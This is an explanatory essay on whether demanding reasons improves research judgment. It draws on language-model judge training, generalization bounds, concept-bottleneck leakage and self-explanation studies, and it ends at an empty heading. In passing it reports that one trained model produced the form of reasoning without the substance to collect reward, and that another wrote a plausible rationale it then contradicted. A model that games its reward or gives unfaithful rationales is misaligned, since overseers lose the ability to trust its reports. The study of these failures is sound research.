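# Does having to explain research judgments make them better or worse?

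## What research judgment is and what it means to require reasons for it

Research judgment, which researchers also call research taste, is the ability to tell which research ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has done the work. Suppose the head of a laboratory had to choose between two computer vision projects before either existed, with staff for only one. Both projects deal with point clouds, the sets of points in space that laser scanners and depth cameras produce, and their papers came out nine days apart in January 2018. *PU-Net* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) presented a neural network that takes a sparse point cloud and fills in more points along the same surface. *Open3D* (Zhou, Park and Koltun, 2018) presented a free software library, in development since 2015, for handling many kinds of three-dimensional data.

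Definitions of research judgment differ in scope. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of what to read along with the choice of problems and methods. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) limits it to judging, before the outcomes are known, which experiments are worth running. Researchers make all of these choices before they have results, and a wrong one wastes a lot of time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) draws on 35 unpublished ideas that took expert researchers an average of 103.4 hours each to carry out.

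### Four yardsticks

Saying that the laboratory head chose well requires a measure of success. The usual measures are citations, publication tier, experimental results and agreement with experts, and they give conflicting results even for this pair.

Open3D has more citations than PU-Net. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the pair as a test case in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They define a paper's impact as the total citations it can expect to receive over all future years, and they call the paper with the larger total the better one. In practice they compare the counts so far, for papers from the same field and period. They acknowledge that such counts miss work whose influence arrives late. Counts also mix different kinds of use, since people cite a library because they ran it, and a method because they built on it or compared against it. Open3D remains in wide use, according to *Joint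 Optimization of Storage and Loading for High-Performance 3D Point Cloud Data* (2026). PU-Net succeeded in a different way. *CU-Net* (2022) lists it as the first deep-learning model for its task and names seven later ones.

Ranking by publication tier reverses the verdict and puts PU-Net ahead of Open3D. Yu and colleagues presented PU-Net at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, while the Open3D website still lists a preprint as the paper to cite. But conference reviewers judge a finished paper, weighing its novelty, excitement and presentation. Wen and colleagues argue that these qualities are often independent of whether the idea works, and that people can fall for mathematically fancy ideas that don't work.

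Experimental results are probably the most objective way to judge between two ideas that compete at the same task. Wen and colleagues take pairs of ideas that one paper compares on at least three benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) and call the idea that wins on more of them the better one. PU-Net and Open3D never competed in this way, and their results have no common scale. Yu and colleagues found that PU-Net's points lay closer to the true surface than those of its rivals, but they had to design some of those rivals themselves because they knew of no earlier deep-learning method for the task. Zhou and colleagues reported that one alignment algorithm ran up to 25 times faster in Open3D than in an older library.

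Even for a single experiment, "success" depends on where someone sets the pass mark. Kanke had AI agents propose small experiments and set a pass mark for each in advance. Four of the proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and all three AI reviewers read all four results as support for that idea. Three of the experiments passed with a mark set at a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed with a mark of 8. A failed experiment can also teach a good deal, which a count of successes leaves out.

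The remaining option is to ask experts. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals, and at first the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed their judgments in pairs, agreement was 49% across all judgments and 68% among those held with strong confidence. Agreement reached 77% in the final benchmark, which kept only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores and went through some further filtering. So the benchmark covers the comparisons that experts find clearest, and it includes no outcomes that would show whether the experts were right. Experts can be wrong together. Kanke recounts that expert raters had found ideas from language models more novel than human ones, but that the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Instead of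 using a panel, Zhong and colleagues score proposals by how closely they match what researchers in the area went on to publish. They note that a proposal nobody matched may still be a good direction that nobody has taken yet.

Different measures of research judgment overlap. One model that Tong and colleagues trained only on citations also picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference. Still, any claim that giving reasons improves research judgment depends on the measure used, and may not hold for another.

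### How a language model learns to judge research

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, because an experimenter can train the same model twice and vary only what it has to write. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make some continuations more probable. An outcome-trained judge is a model trained on records of how ideas turned out, such as benchmark scores or citations.

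The simplest method is label-only training. The developers give the model a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, with the results removed, and then the correct verdict, A or B. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gives the penalty that training reduces as −log P(y | g, A, B), where y is the correct verdict, g the goal, and A and B the two ideas. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The model writes no reasoning, and nothing in the procedure favours patterns that a person could put into words.

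A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Each piece of text the model produces depends on everything before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the verdict. Developers need good examples of reasoning to teach this by imitation, but such examples are scarce. As Mule and colleagues point out, explanations of why one method beat another often consist of things people understood only after seeing the results.

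Training by reward gets around the shortage. The model makes several attempts at the same question, each with its own chain of thought and verdict, and a program checks the verdicts. Tong and colleagues give each correct verdict 1 and each wrong one 0, then subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right, it scores about 1.7 and the other three score about −0.6 each. Training then makes the whole text of the successful attempt, including its reasoning, more probable and the text of the others less probable.

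The checking program gives full marks for the right final letter and none for a wrong one, however careful or muddled the reasoning. Mule and colleagues added a small reward for the outward format of reasoning, and one of their models learned to produce the format without the reasoning and still receive reward.

Wen, Mule, Tong and their colleagues all put each question to the model twice, with the order of the two ideas swapped, and give credit only if the model is right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, not 50%.

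### What a demand for reasons can mean

A rationale is a statement of why one option is better than another. People who say that a research judgment must "be explainable" may want a rationale at different points and for different purposes, and each version of the demand can change the laboratory's choice in a different way.

In one version, the judge writes down the reasons first and then decides in light of them. Suppose the laboratory head leans towards PU-Net because a new kind of network excites her. Asked to write down who would use each result, she notes that PU-Net would serve people who work on filling in point clouds, while Open3D could serve almost anyone with three-dimensional data, and she changes her mind. Writing made her consider something her first reaction left out. But it can also lead her away from a good choice. Suppose instead that she was drawn to Open3D because she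 felt its team would keep the code clean for years. She may find little to write in its favour and more to write about the novelty of PU-Net, which is easy to describe, and so choose PU-Net.

In another version, the judge decides first and writes a rationale afterward. The rationale comes too late to inform the choice, but expecting to write one can still influence it. If she knows she will have to defend the decision to a funder, she may pick PU-Net because "the first neural network for this task" is easy to write and will still look respectable if the project fails. If the request for reasons comes as a surprise, her choice stands unless the reasons look so weak once written down that she reconsiders.

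An explainability filter is a rule that only choices with an acceptable rationale may go ahead. It can change what the laboratory does without changing anyone's opinion. The person choosing may still think Open3D is the better project, but if the funder requires every proposal to name the benchmark on which it will win, PU-Net gets the staff. Zhou and colleagues apply a similar rule within Open3D, adding a new algorithm only if it shows significantly stronger results on a well-known benchmark. That seems sensible for algorithms, but the same test for whole projects would probably have excluded Open3D, whose main aims were usefulness and ease of use. A funder who asked for the expected number of users would have turned down PU-Net instead, so the filter's effect depends a good deal on who decides which rationales are acceptable.

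Writing a chain of thought before the verdict doesn't guarantee that the verdict rests on it. When comparing PU-Net and Open3D, the judge model that Tong and colleagues trained chose Open3D and wrote a sensible rationale about shared tools and broad use. The rationale also included the claim that Open3D had over 10,000 citations by 2025, a figure that was not in the titles, abstracts and dates the model received. Whether or not the figure is right, the model was drawing on what it remembered of how Open3D was later received, which nobody choosing in advance could have known.

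### Better judgment and easier supervision

To measure how a demand for reasons affects accuracy, a study has to compare the same judges on the same choices, with and without the demand. Many comparisons that look relevant don't do this. Wen and colleagues asked 25 experts to predict which of two ideas would do better and to write a rationale each time. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, against 64.4% for a trained model that gave only verdicts. This gap isn't evidence against giving reasons, because the model and the experts differ in almost every respect and nobody asked the experts for verdicts without rationales.

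Training the same base model both ways, once to give only labels and once to reason, comes much closer to a clean comparison. Wen and Mule, with their respective colleagues, both did this. Label-only training did better in Wen's study, while in Mule's the better method depended on the test. But Mule's reasoning models also went through a different training procedure, which may account for some of the difference.

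A rationale can also make a judgment easier to supervise. Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box that people can do little with beyond ranking ideas. A supervisor who can read a rationale can object to a step, spot a fact that the judge should not have had, or refuse to act on an argument that looks wrong. It may be worth giving up some accuracy for that. But being easier to supervise does not make a judgment better. Tong and colleagues show an example in which a model compared two papers and wrote a detailed, plausible case for the one with more citations, then picked the other when the researchers swapped their order. Anyone who read only the first answer would have found it easy to follow and trusted it too much. The dispute over reasons and research judgment is only about accuracy, meaning whether requiring reasons leads to better choices of what to work on.

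### The two claims

People who think that requiring reasons improves judgment argue that anyone judging research has little evidence to learn from. A researcher finishes perhaps a few dozen projects, and the papers used to train a model contain many incidental features along with whatever made them succeed. A reason has to fit into a few sentences, and a short, general one, such as "many people will need this tool", is more likely to hold for the next project than a pattern that fits past cases but is hard to put into words. Written reasons also let the judge and her colleagues check her assumptions, so they can find a false one before the money is spent. Researchers also build on each other's ideas, which they can't do if they can't tell why an idea is promising. On this view, a hunch that nobody can explain is more often a mistake than an insight, and a laboratory that insists on reasons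 will choose better on average, even if it occasionally rejects a good hunch.

People who think that requiring reasons harms judgment point out that experts in many fields reliably see things they cannot fully state. The online note *Research taste is the capacity to recognise what matters* defines taste as recognition that comes before the ability to say why. If that is right, a judge who must decide from her written reasons cannot use part of what she knows, probably the part that took longest to acquire. Her decisions will lean towards whatever is easy to defend, such as a familiar benchmark or a fashionable method. The loss would be greatest for unusual ideas, since the accepted arguments developed around older work. On this view, a judge with a good record should be free to act on a preference she can't explain, and how far she is trusted next time should depend more on the results than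 on the quality of her prose.

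## How putting a judgment into words could limit overfitting

A judge overfits when she learns the accidents of her past cases along with whatever made them succeed. Her judgments then fit those cases well but predict new ones badly. Suppose the laboratory head looks back over 50 choices between two projects and tests 1,000 rules for telling which project would do better, and that every rule is no better than tossing a coin. The best-scoring rule will still typically be right about 36 of the 50 choices, or 72%, but if she adopts it, she will be right about only half of her future ones. With 6,000 past choices, the best-scoring rule would be right only about 52% of the time, and she would probably notice that she had found nothing.

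Research judgment is prone to overfitting because outcomes are few, slow and noisy. Fifty finished projects is a lot for one career, and by the time their citations have built up, the field may have changed so much that early projects are of little use in judging the next one. Noise also makes it hard to tell a good rule from a mediocre one. Suppose one rule picks the better project 90% of the time and another 80%, but chance reverses the recorded outcome in one case out of five. The rules will match the recorded outcome 74% and 68% of the time. Over 50 projects, the standard error on each figure is 6 or 7 points, as large as the gap between them.

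Having to put a judgment into words could act as a regularizer, a constraint that stops a learner from fitting chance patterns. How it would work depends on whether the judge has to state one general rule and apply it to every case or write a fresh rationale each time. A solid mathematical argument supports the idea that stating a general rule can limit overfitting, but the argument for fresh rationales needs extra conditions that ordinary requests for reasons don't meet.

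### One rule for every case

Suppose the laboratory head has to write down a rule of at most 50 words, such as "prefer the project that more people will use", and follow it from then on. She can write only a limited number of different rules in 50 words, and this limits how well the best of them can do by luck alone.

Take one rule that she fixed in advance, and test it on n past cases that are independent of each other and come from the same source as the future ones. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the rule's true error rate exceeds its error rate on those cases by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Now let H be the set of all the rules she might have written, and |H| their number. The chance that at least one of them misleads her by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Call the risk she is willing to run δ, set |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to it, and solve for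 ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where the training error is the share of past cases that the rule gets wrong. Because this holds for all the rules at once, it doesn't matter how hard she searched for the best one.

Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰ possible rules of 50 tokens. That number has 235 digits, but its natural logarithm is only 541. Most of these rules are gibberish, so it seems wasteful to count them all equally. She can instead use a language model to supply a prior, which is a set of weights P(h) on the possible rules h, fixed before she looks at any outcomes. In the bound, ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H|, and rules in natural English get a smaller margin. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that such a rule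 takes 3 bits per token, which corresponds to the model giving each token a probability of about one in eight.

| What the judge chooses among | Past cases | ln\|H\| or ln(1/P(h)) | Margin added to the training error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50-token rules, all weighted equally | 6,000 | 541 | 0.21 |
| 50-token rules, language-model prior | 6,000 | 104 | 0.09 |
| 10-token rules, language-model prior | 50 | 21 | 0.49 |
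| Settings of an 8-billion-parameter model, 16 bits each | 6,000 | 89 billion | about 2,700 |

With 6,000 past comparisons, a natural 50-token rule that was wrong on 20% of them will be wrong on at most 29% of new ones. That guarantee is useful, but a single career provides too little data for much of one. A ten-token rule that was right about all 50 of a researcher's projects could still be wrong about 49% of new ones, and she would need about 1,200 projects to reduce the gap between past and future error rates to 10 percentage points. Putting a rule into words is therefore not enough to make it reliable when she has only her own experience to learn from, although it leaves her less room to fool herself than an unlimited choice of patterns would.

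An error rate can't exceed 1, so the margin of 2,700 for the large model is meaningless (such a bound is called "vacuous"). Counting the model's possible settings therefore gives no information about whether it overfits.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument on image recognition using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. Each classifier consisted of one short text per class and put a picture in the class whose text matched it best. A search program built the texts token by token, trying all 49,408 tokens in the vocabulary and keeping whichever most improved accuracy on the training pictures. Although the search aimed only at training accuracy, the resulting texts misclassified 2.3% of the training pictures and 2.8% of new ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs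 in ten classes. The bound on the error for new pictures, calculated with a language-model prior, was 6.3%. When the researchers gave some of the training pictures random labels, accuracy fell on the training pictures too. Ordinary deep networks can memorise such labels, but the search had too few texts to choose from to do so.

The texts in this experiment didn't have to make sense, and adding the language-model prior to the search barely made them more coherent. The protection against overfitting comes from having few alternatives, not from explaining anything. "Prefer the project with the shorter title" gets about the same margin as "prefer the project that more people will use". A checklist of three yes/no questions with fixed scores would limit overfitting at least as well, without anyone having to say why the questions matter.

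Shorter rules may overfit less, even among rules that make sense. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) worked with 150 to 300 examples, which is closer to what a research group might have. They searched for the best instruction to give a language model that had to recognise hate speech in online comments. A search for accuracy alone produced a 30-word question listing race, religion and other characteristics. It was wrong on 8.7% of the training comments and 14.1% of new ones. A search that minimised the error bound, and so penalised improbable text, produced "Is this hate speech?", which was wrong on 13.1% of the training comments and 11.2% of new ones. These results fit the idea that the longer question overfitted, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

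Both of those instructions were verbal. Akinwande and colleagues also report a comparison between words and no words for very small samples, and there the method without words did better. With 20 training pictures per class on CIFAR-10, the texts were wrong on 13.8% of new pictures. A linear probe, which puts numerical weights on CLIP's internal features and involves no words, was wrong on 3.8%. The theoretical upper bound on the probe's error rate was 2.59, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1, but a method without a useful bound can still have the lower error. The probe probably did well because CLIP had already learned features that distinguish the classes. An experienced researcher's hunches may work similarly, because she learned to see the relevant features of a project from much more than her own 50 outcomes.

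The argument also depends on who reads the rule. Akinwande and colleagues note that their bound is strictly valid only if CLIP's pretraining data did not include the training pictures. The same problem would arise in research if a language model applied the rule "prefer the project that more people will use" after being trained on data showing which projects people went on to use. The rule is short, but the model would also draw on information about the outcomes that the count doesn't include. A human reader can also invalidate the bound by stretching "use" to cover whatever she likes about the project in front of her, because she is then no longer applying one rule.

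### A fresh rationale for each case

Funders and colleagues who ask for reasons usually want a new rationale for each choice, not a rule that covers them all. The natural way to analyse this is with the mathematics of the information bottleneck, a narrow channel between the input and the decision that lets through only part of the input's information.

Let X be everything the judge has to go on, R the rationale she writes, and Y the outcome. The mutual information I(X; R) is the number of bits that X and R carry about each other, and it is zero if they are independent. In the notation used here, the objective that Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, analyse is to choose a way of writing R that minimises

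I(X; R) − β I(R; Y)

The I(X; R) term penalises every detail of the case that the rationale includes, while the I(R; Y) term rewards details that help predict the outcome. β sets how much predictive value a detail must have to be worth including.

However she writes it, the rationale cannot contain more information about the outcome than she had before she wrote it:

I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data processing inequality. It holds because she makes R out of X, so reading R would not improve the prediction of Y for someone who already knew all of X. If she looks up the number of potential users while writing, she adds information to X, and the resulting improvement comes from the lookup. Any other improvement has to come from reduced variance or extra computation.

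Putting a judgment into words could limit overfitting by reducing the variance of the estimates behind it. Suppose a researcher sorts her 50 past projects into 25 detailed kinds, with two projects in each. Her estimate of the success rate for one kind then has a standard error of about 35 percentage points. If her rationale can record only whether a project offers a tool or a method, there might be 25 projects of each kind, and the standard error falls to 10 points. She loses every difference within a kind, including some that mattered, but she couldn't have learned them reliably from so few outcomes.

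Extra computation helps in a different way. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, but someone with five seconds to look at it can't tell whether it is prime. Writing "89 × 97" next to it adds no information in the sense of the inequality, but makes the answer obvious. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) separates the information a text contains from the information a given family of readers can extract. The inequality limits what the text contains, but working something out on paper can increase how much a reader with limited time or ability can use, including the judge herself when she rereads her notes.

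The two benefits pull in opposite directions on length. A bottleneck reduces variance by being narrow, so the rationale should be short. Computation takes space, so the working should be as long as the problem needs. If a language model predicts better after writing a long chain of thought, this is not evidence that words act as a regularizer, and it is more likely that the model used the space to work something out. (Whether explaining helps people and models to generalize in practice is a separate matter for experiments.)

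### When the bottleneck really binds

Variance falls only if the decision is based on the rationale alone. In most cases it isn't, because a language model still has the full descriptions of both ideas in its input when it gives its verdict, and the laboratory head still has both proposals on her desk.

A written rationale works as a bottleneck only if its length is limited and its reader sees nothing else. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one language model is instructed to read a student's past answers and write a summary, within a word limit, that contains whatever is necessary to predict the student's answer to any new question. A second model receives the summary. In one version, the first model may reason step by step before writing the summary, which it marks off so that only that part is passed on. This seems a sensible way to combine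 the benefits of long reasoning and a short summary.

The reader's policy for judging rationales also has to be fixed in advance, or at least limited. Suppose the laboratory head must tick one of eight stock reasons for each project, and a reader learns from past outcomes which reasons to approve. The reader has 2⁸ = 256 possible policies, and by the finite-class bound 50 past projects give a margin of 0.29. With 1,024 possible rationales there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, and the margin is 2.7, which is too large to guarantee anything. A paragraph of prose can express far more than 1,024 rationales. A reader who doesn't know what the words mean and learns only from outcomes could therefore overfit to rationales as easily as to the original proposals. Ordinary readers already know the language, which rules out nearly all of those policies.

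Even a very narrow channel may not prevent overfitting if the writer learned what to write from the same outcomes. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show this with a one-bit code. The writer sends 1 for every case in the training record that succeeded and 0 for every case that failed. On that record, the code is as short as possible and keeps all the information about the outcome, so it solves the bottleneck objective perfectly. It can still be worthless on a new case, because the writer has only memorised a list. A research judge would be doing the same if they had learned to write "promising" about each past success and "unpromising" about each past failure without knowing what the successes or the failures had in common.

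Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that covers this case. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap between true and training error is at most about

√((I(X; R | Y) + I(φ; S)) / n)

Here I(X; R | Y) is the information that the rationale keeps about the case beyond what bears on the outcome, and I(φ; S) is the information that the writer's method φ has absorbed from the particular training record S. A word limit reduces I(X; R | Y) but not I(φ; S), which could be very large for a language model that learned to write rationales from 6,000 outcomes, however brief each rationale is. Keeping I(φ; S) small requires restricting how the writer learns, for example by fixing her method before she sees the outcomes, which is close to asking for a general rule again.

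### Leakage

Leakage happens when a representation meant to carry only certain named facts about a case also carries other information. Researchers have measured it most carefully in concept bottleneck models. These models score a picture on concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", then predict a label, such as the species of bird, from those scores. In principle, the scores are a rationale and the label is a decision based on it.

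In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built an extreme case. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a model to score the remaining pictures on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no. They then trained a second model to predict from those two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even, a task the first model had not been trained to help with. The second model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities, and a picture that looked a little like a 4 got a slightly higher "is a 4" score than one that didn't, so small differences between the scores carried a good deal of information about the picture.

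Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that both had perfect accuracy on concepts and labels, to three decimal places. Replacing a model's concept scores with the true values should do no harm if the label depends on the concepts. One model lost no accuracy after this change, but the other lost 67 percentage points because it had been relying on extra information in its scores. The paper measures this leakage directly as the information a predicted concept gives about the label beyond what the true concept gives, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label.

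One remedy for leakage is to round every score to yes or no and train the concept part separately from the rest. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in models of this kind. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the rounding as an ad hoc bottleneck added to a design that otherwise lacks one. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture a lot about a picture. This is compatible with Parisini's result, because the leakage scores compare each concept with its own true value, and a set of individually accurate answers can still narrow down which picture is being described. A long rationale of true remarks could identify a project in the same way.

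A low leakage score may also mean that the concepts play no part in the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, based on one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the picture instead of from its concepts. The laboratory head who writes a tidy rationale and then decides from the proposals would also get a low leakage score.

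A written rationale can also leak the verdict more crudely, by repeating it. "PU-Net is clearly the stronger project" fully reveals the writer's choice but gives no reason for it. *RORA* (2024) shows that existing methods of scoring rationales are highly sensitive to restatements like this, which make the label easier to predict without explaining it. The measure in *REV* (2022) instead counts only the information about the label that a rationale adds beyond what the input or the label already provides. Restating the verdict limits overfitting no more than having no bottleneck would, because the writer has already made an overfitted judgment from the full case and the reader only copies it.

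Stopping leakage can lower accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports on bird classifiers trained with a deliberately incomplete list of 22 concepts. On new pictures, a model that had to rely on those concepts alone identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed channels reached 73.3%. Any benefit the strict bottleneck gained from lower variance was therefore much smaller than the harm from losing information. The leaky model also used the named concepts much as the strict one did. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted features were the same in both.

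Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, and that such lists normally are. Twenty-two yes/no answers give little to go on for telling 200 species apart, so a better list would reduce the loss of accuracy. But the vocabulary for describing promising research is very unlikely to be close to complete. If so, a judge who gives the reasons she can and also acts on impressions she can't put into words will often do better than one who must decide from the stated reasons alone.

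### The dispute over compression in neural networks

The idea that a good learner discards irrelevant detail became popular partly as an explanation of why neural networks generalize. Wang, Huang and colleagues recount the dispute over this explanation in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021). Naftali Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reported in 2017 that networks first fit their training data, and then their internal representations lose information about the input. They took this compression to be the cause of good generalization. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression phase appears only with certain activation functions (the formulas that units apply to their input) and is absent with other common ones. They also found some networks that generalized well without compressing and others that compressed but generalized badly.

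The reported compression may also have come from the way people estimated it. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that in many ordinary networks, the mutual information between the input and a layer is either infinite or constant, so it can't fall during training. Dubois and colleagues add that invertible networks, whose internal representations can be used to reconstruct the input exactly, perform strongly. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a network must discard information to generalize.

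Later theory is more modest. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe limiting the information in a representation as one way to control error, though "not the only or necessary way". Dubois and colleagues measure compression relative to a particular family of readers, by whether those readers could use the representation to tell apart two cases with the same label. This measure tracked generalization closely across 562 networks. A rationale that passed this test would give a reader no way to tell one successful project from another, and so no accidental details to learn from.

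Wang and colleagues measure how much information the network's weights, rather than its representations, hold about the training set. By this measure, they did find a fitting phase followed by a compression phase with all four activation functions they tried. The corresponding error bound depends on the information in the weights divided by the number of training cases, and it doesn't require words or any narrow channel. So a judge trained on outcomes can generalize well without writing a rationale, as long as its weights store little information about the individual ideas in its training record relative to the number of ideas.

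## Experiments on whether explaining helps people and models generalize

Students tend to learn more when they explain the material to themselves as they study, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. Much of the evidence on whether explaining helps people generalize comes from research on this effect. In these experiments, people explain facts, or cases whose answers they already have, and then take a test. The closest parallel in research is a laboratory head who reviews finished projects, writes down why each succeeded or failed, and uses what she learned to pick the next one.

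### Students who explain to themselves

In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to explain what they understood from three worked examples in a physics textbook. The four who later did better on the chapter's problems averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8. Better students may simply explain more. To test whether explaining itself helps, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to explain each sentence of a 101-sentence text on the human circulatory system (*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, 1994). Ten other pupils read the text twice without being asked to explain it.

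Scores rose by 32 points among the explainers and by 22 among the rereaders. On the harder questions, which required pupils to work out information that wasn't in the text, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the rereaders 12.5. After reading that the septum divides the heart in two and that each side pumps blood to a different place, one pupil added that the septum keeps the blood from mixing. That wasn't in the text, but it is most of the answer to a test question about why a hole in the septum makes oxygen distribution less efficient.

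The explainers also studied about twice as long, 2 hours 5 minutes on average compared with 1 hour 6 minutes. At 22 points in the text, the researchers asked them about the function of a part of the circulatory system, which may have taught them what to look for. So it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from explaining.

*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues of 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. Explaining had an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, which would put a typical explainer ahead of about 71% of the comparison group. The benefit was 0.67 when the comparison group got no extra help, but only 0.35 when it got a ready-made explanation and 0.30 when it used some other study technique. Most studies didn't report whether explainers took longer. In the five that found no difference in study time, the benefit was 0.41,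 so extra time probably doesn't account for all of the benefit.

The kind of explanation may matter too. Twenty of the studies asked people to justify a choice or decision, which is the closest to what a funder asks of a laboratory head, and their average benefit was 0.42. Three asked people to explain their own planning or performance, and their average benefit was 0.19, which could be due to chance. Explaining helped almost as much with recall (0.50) as with transfer to new problems (0.53), although Bisra had expected it to help more with transfer. All of these figures measure how much people learned, not whether justifying a choice improved it.

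### Finding a broad pattern

An explanation often shows that something is an instance of a more general pattern. For example, Bob has a cold because he caught a germ, and germs make people ill. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, reasoned that trying to explain should therefore make people look for broad patterns. They tested this with eight imaginary robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so people could classify 75% of the robots correctly by body shape. They could classify all eight by their feet, which were pointy on every glorp and flat on every drent, but this pattern was harder to notice because no two robots had feet of exactly the same shape.

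In the first experiment, 150 people saw each robot, with its name, for 50 seconds. Half of them typed an explanation of why it might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half typed a description of it. Afterwards, 26 of the 75 explainers reported the foot rule, compared with 6 of the 75 describers. The describers had mentioned feet more often than the explainers, so they hadn't overlooked them. They tended to name the exact shape, such as a triangle, while the explainers used general terms such as "pointy" more often. The explainers were also better at classifying robots whose feet had shapes they hadn't seen before.

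Describing the robots might have made the rule harder to find, so Williams and Lombrozo ran two more experiments with other comparison groups. In one, with 240 people, 40% of those who explained found the foot rule, compared with 13% of those who thought aloud. In the other, with 120 people, 28% of those who explained found it, compared with 13% of those who studied the robots however they liked. Most explainers still missed the foot rule in every experiment. Explaining mainly shifted people towards the rule that covered more cases, rather than making them more likely to find any rule at all. In the first experiment, 40 explainers and 46 describers reported either the foot rule or the body rule.

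Explaining may do this by helping people think of the rule. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* describes an experiment that separated coming up with a hypothesis from weighing it against the evidence, and found that explaining supports the first step. Participants in the robot experiments could check any rule they thought of against a picture of all eight robots, but a laboratory head who thinks of a rule while writing her reasons has only a few noisy outcomes to check it against.

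### Learning when the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hurt learning when the pattern is unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this by having 240 people sort ten vehicles into two made-up kinds, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had a unique colour and a feature that suggested a cold or a warm climate, such as "drives on glaciers" or "used on safaris". For half of the participants, climate always predicted the kind. For the other half, it was wrong for two of the ten vehicles, and the experimenters picked these exceptions at random in each round, so participants could get all ten right only by memorising the colours. After each guess, participants saw the correct answer, and then they either explained it or thought aloud for seven seconds. They continued until they had sorted all ten correctly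 or completed 15 rounds.

With the unreliable pattern, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. With the reliable pattern, the explainers learned slightly faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

A second experiment, with 164 people, gave similar results for a more natural task. Participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Age and personality each predicted this either perfectly or with two exceptions, but participants could instead memorise who gave by name and photograph. The comparison group knew they would have to explain each person's behaviour later but didn't explain it while studying. When there were exceptions, the explainers made more errors, by about half a standard deviation. The difference was clear only for the people who broke the pattern, and it remained in the fifth and last round, after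 the explainers had seen the right answers several times. When there were no exceptions, explaining made no detectable difference. Because both groups expected to give explanations, the harm must have come from producing them while learning.

The benefit and the harm seem to have the same cause. At the end of the vehicle experiment, the explainers knew the climate features better than the other group and the colours worse, whether or not the pattern had exceptions. Whether this was useful depended on the task. "It's a Dax because it's the blue one" is a perfect predictor but a poor explanation, since it doesn't connect the blue vehicle with any other. People who are trying to explain are likely to pass over facts like this, so in this respect explaining acts like a regularizer.

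These experiments may make explaining look worse than it would be for research judgment. Participants classified the same ten vehicles repeatedly, so memorising their colours worked. A new vehicle would have a new colour, so someone who had only memorised colours would have to guess, while someone who had learned the climate pattern would still be right about 80% of the time. Research judgment is always about new projects. Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can help when a pattern is noisy but real.

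They also recount a finding by Kuhn and Katz (2009) that is more worrying for research. Students who had explained causal claims were more likely afterwards to defend a claim by describing how it might work, and to ignore evidence on whether the cause and effect occurred together. A laboratory head could easily make the same mistake. If she has explained several past successes by the novelty of the method, she may find the next novel method convincing because she can see how it would succeed, and ignore her own record of how often such methods do.

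### Language in training and language in the decision

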